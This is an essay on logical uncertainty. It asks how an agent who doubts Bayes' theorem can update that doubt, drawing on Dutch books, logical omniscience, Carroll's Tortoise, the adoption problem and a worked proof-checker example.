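# Logical Uncertainty and Self-Reference: Updating One's Credence in Bayes' Theorem

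## Credences, Bayes' theorem and logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic and one's axioms already settle. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine whether 2,027 is prime, but someone who hasn't worked it out yet may be unsure. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study what probabilities such a person should assign, and how those probabilities should change as the person works on the problem. Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of rational degrees of belief, is hard to apply to logical uncertainty because in its usual form it leaves no room for doubt about logic.

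Uncertainty about Bayes' theorem looks especially awkward, because Bayesians often use the theorem to calculate the effect of new evidence. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the theorem is true, and then hears a respected mathematician claim that the usual proof contains an error. The obvious way to work out how sure she should be now is to apply Bayes' theorem. But then she relies on the theorem to decide how far to rely on it, and the case starts to resemble the paradoxes of self-reference, such as "This sentence is false". Whether it is really paradoxical depends on what the Bayesian rules are and which agents can follow them.

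### Credences and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most Bayesians accept as the core of their view. Probabilism requires a person's credences at any one time to obey the axioms of probability. Conditionalization governs how credences should change when evidence comes in.

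The axioms, as they appear for sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, are these:

1. P(A) is never below 0.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A tautology is a sentence that is true purely because of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine its parts, like "it is raining or it is not raining". Some authors extend axiom 2 to every logical truth, and some extend it to every necessary truth. "If b has property F, then something has property F" is a logical truth but not a tautology, because it depends on the meaning of "something". "Nothing is both red and green all over" is plausibly a necessary truth but not a logical one. These distinctions matter here because a person who is certain only of tautologies can still doubt a great deal of mathematics. "Coherent" will mean that an agent's credences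 obey the axioms and assign credence 1 to every logical truth.

Two consequences come up repeatedly. First, P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because "A or not A" is a tautology and A and "not A" are incompatible. Second, if A entails C, then P(A) ≤ P(C), because A and "not C" are then incompatible, so P(A) + P(not C) = P(A or not C) ≤ 1.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

The probability of H given E is the share of E's probability that falls where H is also true:

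P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

Bayes' theorem follows in two lines. Apply the ratio once in each direction, then divide by P(E):

P(H|E)P(E) = P(H and E) = P(E|H)P(H)

P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / P(E)

The derivation assumes that P(H) and P(E) are above 0, and it uses the arithmetic of fractions and the fact that "H and E" has the same probability as "E and H". It assumes nothing about the physical world. B stands for the general sentence that the formula holds for every probability function and every such H and E. The doubter in the example is only 95% sure of B.

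Conditionalization is the norm that, on learning exactly E, one's new credence in H should equal one's old credence in H given E. E must be everything one learned. For example, a person who hears a witness testify and also notices that the witness is drunk has learned more than the testimony. To conditionalize, one lowers the credence of every possibility that E excludes to 0, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. If a person thought one of the remaining possibilities was twice as likely as another before, she still does afterwards.

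Take a disease that affects 1% of a population, and a test that comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease and for 9% of people who don't. Let H be the hypothesis that a certain person, about whom nothing else is known, has the disease, and E the news that her test was positive. The prior credence in H is 0.01. A positive result can come about in two ways, so

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981

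P(H|E) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The new credence in H should be about 0.092, which is far lower than many people expect. It is low because healthy people are so numerous that false positives far outnumber true positives. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. So 90 of the 981 people who test positive have the disease, or about 0.092.

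The head count gives the answer without any mention of Bayes' theorem. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of its case studies uses the theorem. Following the philosopher John Earman, it holds that Bayesian epistemology is named after Thomas Bayes because his 1763 essay already contained the core ideas of the two norms. B is a mathematical statement and conditionalization is a norm, so believing B is different from following conditionalization.

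### Dutch books

The best-known argument that credences should obey the axioms is the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together lose her money however things turn out. Suppose an agent with credence 0.75 in A will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true. If her credence in "not A" is 0.30, she will likewise pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so she spends $105, collects $100, and loses $5 whether or not A is true. Any violation of the axioms exposes an agent to some set of bets like this. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955: if an agent's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at her own odds guarantees her a loss. David Lewis gave a similar argument for conditionalization, in which an agent who plans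 to update in any other way accepts bets now and later that lose money overall.

Nobody has to bet, and most defenders of the argument treat the sure loss as a sign that something is wrong with the credences, whether or not anyone offers the bets. A limitation of the converse theorem matters more here. If axiom 2 covers only tautologies, an agent can satisfy all three axioms and still face a sure loss, for instance by betting against "if b has F, then something has F". Blocking that loss requires extending the axiom to all logical truths. So anyone who accepts the betting argument has reason to require certainty about all of logic.

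### Theories, proofs and theorems

Mathematicians and logicians use formal theories to make the notion of "settled by one's axioms" precise. A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. A theory is consistent if no sentence is a theorem along with its negation. Consistency matters because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. A coherent person also cannot be certain of the axioms of an inconsistent theory, because she would have to give credence 1 to both a sentence and its negation.

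The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so sentences of arithmetic can describe what is provable in PA itself, which is how self-reference in the strict sense arises.

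Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding out whether a sentence has a proof is much harder. In the logic of "every" and "some", no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Truth tables can show whether a sentence is a tautology, but each additional basic sentence doubles the number of rows.

### Why a coherent agent learns nothing from a theorem

Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one is certain of. The probability axioms imply it. We can picture an agent's credence as a total of 1 spread over all the possibilities. The agent's credence in a sentence is the sum over the possibilities where the sentence is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so the agent's credence in it is 1.

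Certainty about ordinary theorems takes one more step. Suppose an agent is certain of the axioms of some theory and T is a theorem of that theory. The proof of T is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. The agent has credence 0 that any given one of them is false, so her credence that at least one is false is at most the sum of those zeros, which is 0. She is therefore certain of their conjunction. Since the conjunction entails T, her credence in T must also be 1.

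Now let her "learn" T. For any H,

P(H|T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H and T) = P(H).

Dividing by P(T) changes nothing because P(T) is 1. The last step holds because the credence that H is true and T is false is 0. Conditioning on a theorem therefore leaves every credence unchanged. Bayesians sometimes treat a day without new evidence as a day on which one learns a logical truth, and conclude that one's credences should stay the same.

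*Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, applies the same reasoning to the proposal that mathematicians should assign probabilities to open conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them and has probability 1. If its negation follows, it has probability 0. An intermediate probability is possible only if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows, and even then no newly proved theorem can change it, because theorems have probability 1. The post also considers assigning probabilities only to sentences that are easy to deduce. The conjecture may then have only a lower and an upper bound instead of a probability, and these bounds are of little use because every probability that is assigned is 0 or 1. The post calls the Bayesian agent "a very, very bad formalization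 of a human mathematician". That seems right for the standard probability axioms, but a weaker set might do better.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity entailed the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, even though he had made no new observation. He had learned that the theory implied the old data, and a coherent agent would have been certain of that implication before starting the calculation.

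### Doubting a tautology

People can reasonably doubt even tautologies. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's Law: if (if (if p then q) then p) then p. She understands the formula but, like almost everyone, does not see at a glance that it is a tautology, so she fills in the table row by row.

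Suppose she begins with credence 0.9 that any given row will come out true, and treats the four rows as independent. Her initial credence in the law is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

| p | q | If p then q | If (if p then q) then p | Peirce's Law | Her credence that the law is a tautology, after this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | 0.73 |
| T | F | F | T | T | 0.81 |
| F | T | T | F | T | 0.90 |
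| F | F | T | F | T | 1 |

Her credences violated the axioms until the last row, even though this looks like a model of sensible inquiry. At 0.66, she would have thought 66 cents a fair price at which to sell a bet that pays a dollar if the law is true, and she would have been certain to lose 34 cents.

One can reply that the loss was not "sure" in a sense that reflects badly on her, since she couldn't have foreseen it before doing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a sharper version of this reply. Suppose someone must post odds on a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. If her credence is strictly between 0 and 1, a bookmaker who knows the answer is guaranteed to be able to take money from her. If she makes a wild guess of 1, she might escape the loss. But a credence of 0.5 reflects what she knows, unlike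 the wild guess. If the betting argument favours the guess, it seems to be a test of something other than how well her credences fit her evidence.

Pettigrew sides with the student and, following an approach Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, weakens the axioms so that she counts as rational. Other philosophers keep logical omniscience as a standard for ideal agents. This disagreement does not affect what the standard axioms imply about Bayes' theorem. The theorem's proof uses the ratio formula, some elementary algebra, and the axioms of probability as a definition of "probability function". A coherent agent who is certain of the algebra therefore has credence 1 in B, and also in B given any evidence E to which she gives positive credence. When the respected mathematician announces an error in the proof, the agent concludes that the mathematician is mistaken. Doubting B would require a different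 and much stranger doubt, about the rules for multiplying and dividing numbers.

So a coherent agent who accepts ordinary arithmetic never updates her credence in Bayes' theorem. The person who is 95% sure of it has already violated the axioms. The question of how she should respond to the mathematician's report arises only for agents who, like her and every other human being, are not logically omniscient.

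## Believing a theorem and following a rule

Saying that a person "uses Bayes' theorem" may mean that she believes the mathematical sentence B, that she is subject to conditionalization (the norm about how credences should change), that she believes she ought to follow that norm, or that she is disposed to revise her credences as it requires. Any one of these can be true without the others. The person who is 95% sure of Bayes' theorem has some doubt about B, but that doubt need not extend to the norm, her belief that she ought to follow it, or her disposition to do so.

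### B, the norm, the belief and the disposition

Someone who doubts B doubts a piece of mathematics. They suspect that the two sides of the formula are unequal for some probability function and some H and E. Many people believe B without being Bayesians in any sense. A statistician who thinks that probabilities are long-run frequencies, and that degrees of belief have no place in science, accepts B and teaches its proof. When she loses her keys, she follows no particular rule in revising her hunches about where they are.

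Doubting the norm means doubting that conditionalizing is the right way to respond to evidence. One common reason is that conditionalizing on E leaves a person with credence 1 in E. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, gives the example of someone who sees her friend through a window in poor light and perhaps shouldn't be certain that her friend is outside. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule for such cases, which lets experience change the credence in E to a value below 1. Jeffrey did not dispute B, and in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* he counts himself a Bayesian, though not by the definition Ian Hacking gave in 1967.

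A norm can apply to a person who has neither the beliefs nor the disposition, because a norm, unlike a belief, is not a state of mind. If conditionalization is the right standard, a child who has never heard of probability and jumps to conclusions falls short of it. Meacham borrows David Christensen's comparison of Bayesian norms to a description of perfect tournament chess. Such norms give people an ideal to aim at, but nobody should expect them to work as instructions for reasoners with limited time and memory.

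That leaves room for a person to accept the ideal and still doubt that she ought to follow it herself. Suppose she has received new evidence, and some of her existing credences also conflict with what she knows about the chances. If she can make only one correction at a time, Meacham argues, it isn't clear that she should update on the new evidence first. Someone else might believe that she ought to conditionalize without believing B or following the rule. A medical student, for example, accepts on her professor's authority that she ought to conditionalize. She has never seen B written down and has no opinion about it. When a test comes back positive, she forgets how rare the disease is and concludes that the patient is probably ill.

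Doubt about the disposition is an empirical doubt about oneself, which the student could settle by keeping a record of her judgments. An agent with only the disposition could be a machine that holds 10,000 cards, each giving the health and test result of one person in the earlier disease test example. When the machine receives a positive result, it throws out every card with a negative result, and the share of cards for ill people rises from 0.01 to about 0.092. If we treat that share as the machine's credence, the machine conditionalizes, although it has no beliefs about theorems or norms.

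Having the disposition takes more than ending up with the right credences. Suppose a person glimpses a vase in dim light. Beforehand her credences were 1/4 for blue, 1/4 for green and 1/2 for neither. Afterwards they are 1/100 for blue and 99/100 for green. She has become certain that the vase is blue or green, and conditionalizing on that would have given her 1/2 for each. But she hasn't made a mistake, because the glimpse did more than rule out the other colours. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, uses cases like this to argue that most statements of the norm omit a causal condition. On his view, the norm applies only when the new certainty in E causes all the other changes. By that standard, a person who got the right credences from a knock on the head would not have conditionalized.

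### Why B does not entail the norm

Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the probability axioms relate credences that a person holds at a single time. P(H|E) is a ratio of two such credences. She needs a further assumption, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption, to conclude that her credence in H should equal that ratio once she learns E.

The disease test shows that believing the theorem differs from following the rule. Before the result, the agent's credence in H is 0.01 and her conditional credence P(H|E) is about 0.092. She then learns E and raises her credence in H to 0.5 rather than 0.092. Her old credences obeyed the axioms, and her new ones can too, with credence 1 in E and 0.5 in each of H and "not H". B holds for both sets, and with the new credences the formula gives 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

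She has violated conditionalization, though she can be certain of B the whole time. No theorem about a single probability function could show this violation, because it lies in how two probability functions are related. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observes that the classical Dutch book arguments have the same limit and leave open how to move from one coherent set of credences to another. This is why Lewis's betting argument for conditionalization needed bets at two different times.

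So the doubter could become fully convinced of B and still be undecided about how to respond to evidence. She could also lose some confidence in B and go on conditionalizing as before.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

One might hope to close the gap by giving the agent more beliefs. If B isn't enough, perhaps she should also believe the norm, or believe that the norm applies to the case in front of her. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this can't work in general. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

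1. Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
3. Therefore (Z), these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts the two premises but says it does not yet accept the conditional "if the premises are true, Z is true". Achilles asks it to accept the conditional as well, and the Tortoise agrees, provided he writes it in his notebook as an extra premise. Achilles then says the Tortoise must accept Z, because Z follows from all three premises. The Tortoise hasn't accepted the new conditional, "if these three premises are true, Z is true", but is happy to add it to the list. Achilles declares that logic will force the Tortoise to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down too. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached step one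 thousand and one, with several million to go.

The Tortoise never rejects anything true, and every conditional it accepts is correct. By the end it has far more premises than any reader of Euclid needs, but it hasn't drawn the conclusion from them. Adding a rule as a premise gives the Tortoise one more thing to reason from, but it must still infer the conclusion.

The same thing happens to an agent with no disposition to update. Suppose its memory contains the credences from the disease test, and it learns that the test was positive. Its credence in H stays at 0.01. A programmer then adds B to its list of certainties. If the agent can do arithmetic, it may now work out that P(H|E) is about 0.092, but this was already its conditional credence, and its credence in H is still 0.01. The programmer adds "on learning E, one's credence in H should become P(H|E)". The agent comes to believe that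 its credence in H should be 0.092, but leaves it at 0.01. The programmer can add that one should always adjust one's credences to match such conclusions, and then that one should follow that advice too. None of these additions changes the 0.01, because something has to overwrite that number, and adding a sentence to the list doesn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in his 2008 essay *Created Already in Motion* that any mind must have some working dynamics before an argument can affect it, just as a program cannot run on a rock.

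Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, describe what stops the regress in actual devices. An old mechanical calculator adds by following an algorithm that is built into its gears but not stated anywhere in the machine. A general-purpose computer does contain statements of the rules it follows, in its program, but it can follow them only because its hardware follows other rules that are not written down in it. At some point a device has to follow a rule without first reading it.

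### The adoption problem

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke turned Carroll's story into an argument about changing one's logic, and Romina Padró later named it the adoption problem. Padró's *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* divides adopting a logical principle into two phases. A person first accepts the principle and then, because they accept it, develops a practice of reasoning by it. Kripke and Padró claim that some basic principles can never be adopted this way, since a person who already reasons by such a principle has no need to adopt it and anyone else is unable to.

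*The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) retells Kripke's example of someone who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances. She believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but she can't tell whether that raven is black. A friend she trusts tells her that all universal statements imply each of their instances. She accepts this principle, but it doesn't help her. To apply it to the ravens, she would have to reason that "all ravens are black" implies its instances because it is a universal statement and all universal statements imply their instances. That reasoning itself goes from a universal statement to an instance, which is the step she can't make.

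Fairbank and Hlobil call a principle fundamental if applying it when it is newly accepted requires an inference of the kind it describes. Many rules of logic aren't fundamental. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) imagine someone who can't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". A friend tells him that if a predicate holds of a thing, then there is something it holds of. He substitutes "white" and "this piece of paper" to get "if this piece of paper is white, then something is white". He already accepts that the paper is white, so he concludes that something is white. He needed only to be able to substitute particular expressions into a general pattern and to use modus ponens, which means inferring q from p and "if p then q". Cohnitz and Nicolai generalize this into a method by which a person with those two abilities can adopt a range of other rules. They conclude that the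 adoption problem, so far as it is real, affects a small core of reasoning that anyone who wants to revise her logic will already have.

Conditionalization is not part of this core. Suppose a person with ordinary deductive abilities who has never conditionalized comes to accept the norm. She learns E, notes that her old credence in H given E was 0.092, and concludes that her new credence in H should be 0.092. This requires substitution, modus ponens and perhaps some division. None of these steps is an instance of conditionalization, so the norm is not fundamental, and Kripke's argument gives no reason to think she can't adopt it.

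She does need two other things. The first is a tendency to bring her credences into line with her conclusions about what they should be. People have this tendency only imperfectly. Devitt and Roberts note that nearly everyone is prone to ignore base rates, as the medical student did, and that people who have learned about the mistake try to avoid it and sometimes succeed. The second is some way of responding to evidence before she has heard of conditionalization, since otherwise she could not have accepted the norm because of someone's word or argument. If an agent has no way of changing its credences in response to evidence, nobody can teach it one by giving it evidence. Something like Kripke's dilemma therefore does arise, but for the general ability to learn, of which conditionalization is only one form.

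Philosophers disagree about whether practice counts as adoption. Devitt and Roberts compare learning to reason with learning the Fosbury Flop, a style of high jump in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards. Someone who accepts a description of the technique can use it to train until the movements become automatic. They concede that Kripke's reasoner could not train herself this way, because applying an instruction like "whenever you have a belief about all Fs and want to know about a particular F, infer the instance" takes the kind of inference she lacks. But a coach could take her through many examples, telling her what to infer in each. Padró rules out training because she thinks acceptance of the principle should be the sole reason for the new practice. Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn a skill from a description. Their reply seems fair if the question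 is whether people can change how they reason, but it doesn't refute Padró's narrower claim that acceptance alone isn't enough. The dispute matters less for conditionalization, because a person who can already apply general instructions to particular cases can train herself, for example by practising on medical tests until she accounts for the base rate automatically.

Machines don't have to go through any of this, because a programmer can simply write the update routine. The routine's text might even be identical to a passage in the machine's database about how ideal agents behave, but only the routine changes the machine's credences, because the processor runs it. Installing the routine is closer to brain surgery than to persuasion. A programmer could also build a machine that rewrites its routine to match its own conclusions about the best way to update. Such a machine would adopt conditionalization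 in something like Padró's sense, but only because an earlier routine turned its conclusions into changes in its code.

### Reasoning as a Bayesian and endorsing it

If following conditionalization and endorsing it are separate, an agent might follow it and have good reason not to endorse it. Abram Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes simple from reflective belief in Bayesianism. A simple Bayesian reasons by the laws of probability and updates by Bayes' rule. A reflective Bayesian accepts the further claims that would justify doing so, such as that one of her hypotheses is true, or at least best. Neither kind of belief implies the other. Ethics has a similar split. A consequentialist might find that people do the most good when they follow virtue ethics, and so endorse virtue ethics without using it to judge anything herself.

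Demski's main example is a Bayesian who watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Suppose she starts at even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and her credence in that hypothesis is above 0.999. When tails are ten ahead, it is below 0.001. A fair coin will eventually produce leads of any size in both directions, so her credence swings back and forth forever. She would predict better if she stopped updating and stayed at even odds, since she would then give the next flip a 1/2 chance of heads. Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would be better still, but neither change is a Bayesian update.

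*Reflective Bayesianism* concludes that a simple Bayesian can prefer to update in some other way, but she can't get this preference from her credences about the coin. She is certain that the coin has one of the two biases, so she gives endless swings a probability of 0 and expects conditionalization to lead her to the truth. To foresee the problem, she would have to ask whether her list of hypotheses was any good.

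Mathematical questions offer a simpler reason. Demski points out that a Bayesian can believe that someone or something else knows more than she does without knowing what it knows, so she need not think her own credences are the best available. Demski accepts that she must think them at least as good as any rival set she can see in full, since she would switch to a better one. But a person who is unsure of the factors of a large number can prefer an accurate factoring program's answer to her own credences before she has run it. Someone who is 95% sure of B could likewise prefer the verdict of a reliable proof checker to her own 95%, whichever way the verdict goes.

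## Updating on evidence about the theorem one updates with

Suppose the person who is 95% sure of Bayes' theorem gives the usual proof to a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier lines. The verdict raises the same difficulty as the mathematician's report, since the usual way to decide how much to change her credence is to apply Bayes' theorem.

### How the question arose

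Yudkowsky's *Infinite Certainty* (2008) uses calibration to examine whether anyone should ever be completely certain of a mathematical statement. A person is well calibrated if 99% of the statements she is 99% sure of are true. So if she claims to be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, she implies that she could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and get only about one wrong. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible for statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but not for statements like "53 is prime". A credence of 99.9999% would imply about one error in a million statements, which would take about a year to make, talking 16 hours a day. A credence of exactly 1 would imply that she could go on making such statements forever without a mistake.

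Some readers thought this was too pessimistic. Seeing that 53 is prime only takes noticing that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and one commenter thought he would have to be insane to get that wrong. Others replied that people misread, mistype and get tired. In a chat session from around that time, a player who had been awake for a full day classified 39, 41, 43, 47 and 49 correctly and then called 51 prime, although it is 3 × 17.

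Yudkowsky ended by quoting Rafal Smigrodski, who said that people should be able to use Bayes' rule in practice even if they are less than fully certain of the mathematics behind it. Smigrodski wasn't totally sure that he always had to be unsure. But if he assigned a statement a probability of 1, he could never take it back, and he wrote, "I don't like the idea of not being able to change my mind, ever."

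Smigrodski didn't explain how to revise a doubt about Bayes' rule when new evidence comes in. In a 2010 online discussion, one participant argued that Bayesian updating couldn't do this. If we admit that any of our arguments might be wrong, we have to give some probability to the claim that Bayesian updating is flawed, and it seems absurd to adjust that probability by Bayesian updating. The participant also described a more ordinary case, in which someone whose mathematical ability you respect publishes a new theorem about how to update in certain situations. You can't quite follow the proof or assess the objections other readers have raised, and you have to decide whether to start using the theorem.

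Another participant suggested keeping several reasoners in one's head, including at least one who doubts the Bayesian's assumptions, and giving more votes to those who do well. The first participant answered that if all of them used Bayesian updating, a flaw in it would affect them all, and that if some didn't, one would need complete confidence in the voting scheme instead.

### The argument

The worry can take the form of an argument about the person with the proof checker:

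1. Her credence in B is below 1.
2. Evidence about B should change that credence.
3. To find the right change, she has to calculate it with Bayes' theorem.
4. She may rely on a calculation only if she is confident of everything it relies on.
5. Therefore, she may not rely on the calculation that would tell her how to respond to evidence about B.

If this is right, she knows that she ought to change her mind but has no legitimate way to work out by how much.

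The argument doesn't apply to a coherent agent, whose credence in B is 1. The first premise just describes the doubter, although her credence of 0.95 is possible only under a weaker set of axioms. The second premise holds for any evidence whose probability depends on whether B is true. For someone who can't see the answer herself, this can include an expert's opinion, a counterexample or a proof checker's verdict. The third and fourth premises are more doubtful, and a numerical example helps show why.

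### The proof checker's verdict

Suppose the checker returns "valid" with probability 0.99 if B is true and 0.05 if B is false. Otherwise it returns "invalid". With Bayes' theorem, the doubter would calculate:

P(valid) = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9405 + 0.0025 = 0.943

P(B|valid) = 0.9405 / 0.943 ≈ 0.997

P(invalid) = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0095 + 0.0475 = 0.057

P(B|invalid) = 0.0095 / 0.057 = 1/6

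A verdict of "valid" changes her credence little because she expected it. A surprising verdict of "invalid" would take her from 95% sure that the theorem is true to 83% sure that it is false. Weighted by their probabilities, her two possible new credences average to her original one (0.943 × 0.997 + 0.057 × 1/6 ≈ 0.95), so she can't expect consulting the checker to raise or lower her credence on average.

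The calculation for "invalid" looks self-defeating, because she has used the theorem to conclude that the theorem is probably false. But she can get the same number by counting cases, as in the disease test. Imagine 10,000 mathematical statements of which she is exactly as sure as she is of B. If she is well calibrated, 9,500 of them are true. She runs the checker on all of them and counts the results:

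| | "Valid" | "Invalid" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement true | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Statement false | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 9,430 | 570 | 10,000 |

If the checker returns "invalid" for B, she crosses out the "valid" column. That leaves 570 statements, of which 95 are true, so her credence in B is 1/6. If it returns "valid", she crosses out the "invalid" column, and her credence is 9,405/9,430, or about 0.997. In both cases she rescales the shares of the remaining statements so that they add up to 1. She doesn't use Bayes' theorem, because she never converts P(invalid|B) into P(B|invalid).

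The doubter can accept the figure of 9,405 without having any view about B. It is 99% of 95% of 10,000, and taking 99% of 9,500 is ordinary arithmetic. One might object that this only moves the theorem into the table, since the proof of Bayes' theorem also multiplies a likelihood by a prior. The doubter does need that multiplication if she starts from percentages, but an agent that had stored the four counts from the beginning wouldn't.

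Bayes' theorem is therefore a shortcut for agents that store priors and likelihoods instead of the whole table. The saving is negligible here, but it grows quickly with the number of checkers. A full table for 20 checkers, each returning one of two verdicts, has 2²¹ cells, or more than two million. If the checkers' errors are independent once we know whether the statement is true, an agent needs only 41 numbers: one prior, plus two likelihoods for each checker. No human could store the full table, so people have good practical reasons to use the theorem.

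The third premise is therefore false as stated, because the doubter doesn't have to use the theorem. She still needs an updating rule, though. When she crosses out a column and rescales what is left, she is conditionalizing, and if she did nothing when the verdict arrived, her credence would stay at 0.95. Someone could restate the argument with doubt about conditionalization in place of doubt about B, and the table wouldn't refute that version. Whether it succeeds would depend on whether a rule can legitimately be used to assess itself.

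### Relying on mathematics one doubts

The fourth premise is ambiguous, because "confident" might mean certain or fairly sure. If it means certain, the premise is too strict. It would rule out using a calculator, since nobody is certain that her calculator works or that she copied the numbers correctly. If it means fairly sure, the doubter meets the requirement, since she is 95% sure of B when she consults the checker. Smigrodski was right that a person can use mathematics she is not certain of.

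After a verdict of "invalid", though, her credence in B is 1/6, and she is no longer even fairly sure of it. Can she still trust the calculation that got her there? I think the best reply is that the calculation never relied on B in its full generality. B is a statement about every probability function, and she used only one instance of it:

9,405/9,430 = (9,405/9,500 × 9,500/10,000) / (9,430/10,000)

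She can check this by cancelling 9,500 and 10,000, and can check the instance for "invalid" in the same way. B entails both equations, so if her credences are coherent, she is at least as sure of each equation as of B, and after cancelling she will be much surer. Similarly, someone who doubts that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes can be quite sure that 10 is 3 + 7.

She may still worry that she has made a mistake. *Assessing the evidence differently*, a 2011 weblog post, proposes a way to allow for this. Alice has tested positive for a disorder that affects one person in 10,000, and the test is 99% accurate both for people who have the disorder and for people who don't. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 0.01 that she has it. But suppose you are only 90% confident that you have assessed the evidence correctly, and your other 10% goes to the view that it supports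 a probability of 0.9. Your credence should then be an average of the two assessments, weighted by your confidence in each:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

That is about ten times the figure from the theorem. If you then learn that someone who may be as good at this as you are reached 0.9 from the same information, your credence should rise further. An ideal agent would ignore this, because someone else's miscalculation has no bearing on Alice's health. The post therefore distinguishes a norm for ideal agents, who should proportion their beliefs to the evidence, from a secondary norm for agents who know they may have assessed the evidence wrongly.

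The same method applies to the doubter. Suppose she is 95% confident in her calculation, and gives the other 5% to the view that the verdict is worthless and she should stay at 0.95. After "valid", her credence is 0.95 × 0.997 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.995 instead of 0.997. After "invalid", it is about 0.21 instead of 0.17. These changes are small. Alice's was larger because her two assessments were far apart and the first was close to 0, so the second contributed most of the total even with a small weight.

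The result also depends on the choice of weight. If the doubter used her new credence in B as the weight after "invalid", she would put 1/6 on the calculation and 5/6 on ignoring the verdict, and would end up at about 0.82. But this would confuse her confidence in the general theorem with her confidence in one piece of arithmetic. She has checked the arithmetic, and doubting B gives her no reason to recount 95 out of 570. Some philosophers and bloggers worry that such doubts multiply, since she could also doubt the weights, but with the table, at least, her doubt about B doesn't require her to discount the calculation.

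### Credences of exactly 0 and 1

Smigrodski's complaint about certainty is correct for anyone who conditionalizes. Like the coherent agent, such a person cannot lower a credence of 1 in response to evidence she had given a credence above 0.

The same barrier appears when credence is expressed as odds. The odds in favour of B are P(B)/P(not B), or 19 to 1 for the doubter. A verdict of "valid" multiplies them by 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, which makes them about 376 to 1. If five checkers with independent errors all returned "valid", the odds would be about 58 million to 1. Certainty would require infinite odds, which no finite number of such verdicts can produce.

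Yudkowsky concluded from this that nobody should have a credence of 0 or 1 in anything. But probability theory uses 0 and 1 all the time. For example, P(A|A) is 1 whenever it is defined. In the discussion that followed *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky admitted that this case gave him the most trouble. He first suggested treating it as a rule for simplifying expressions, so that no proposition had to have probability 1. Later he pointed out that P(A|A) is P(A)/P(A), and said that such a ratio could equal 1 without being a probability. Other commenters objected that conditional probabilities obey the same axioms as any others.

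The objectors seem to have the better of this exchange, because conditionalization turns conditional credences into ordinary ones. When an agent conditionalizes on E, her new credence in E is her old P(E|E), which is 1. So someone who rejects credences of 1 can't conditionalize in the strict sense. She can use Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence instead. Suppose the doubter sees the word "invalid" on the screen but is only 99.9% sure that she has read it correctly. Her new credence in B is then

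0.999 × 1/6 + 0.001 × 0.997 ≈ 0.1675

instead of 0.1667. This removes certainty about the evidence at very little cost, but it doesn't remove every 1 from the theory. The probabilities of "valid" and "invalid" still have to add up to 1.

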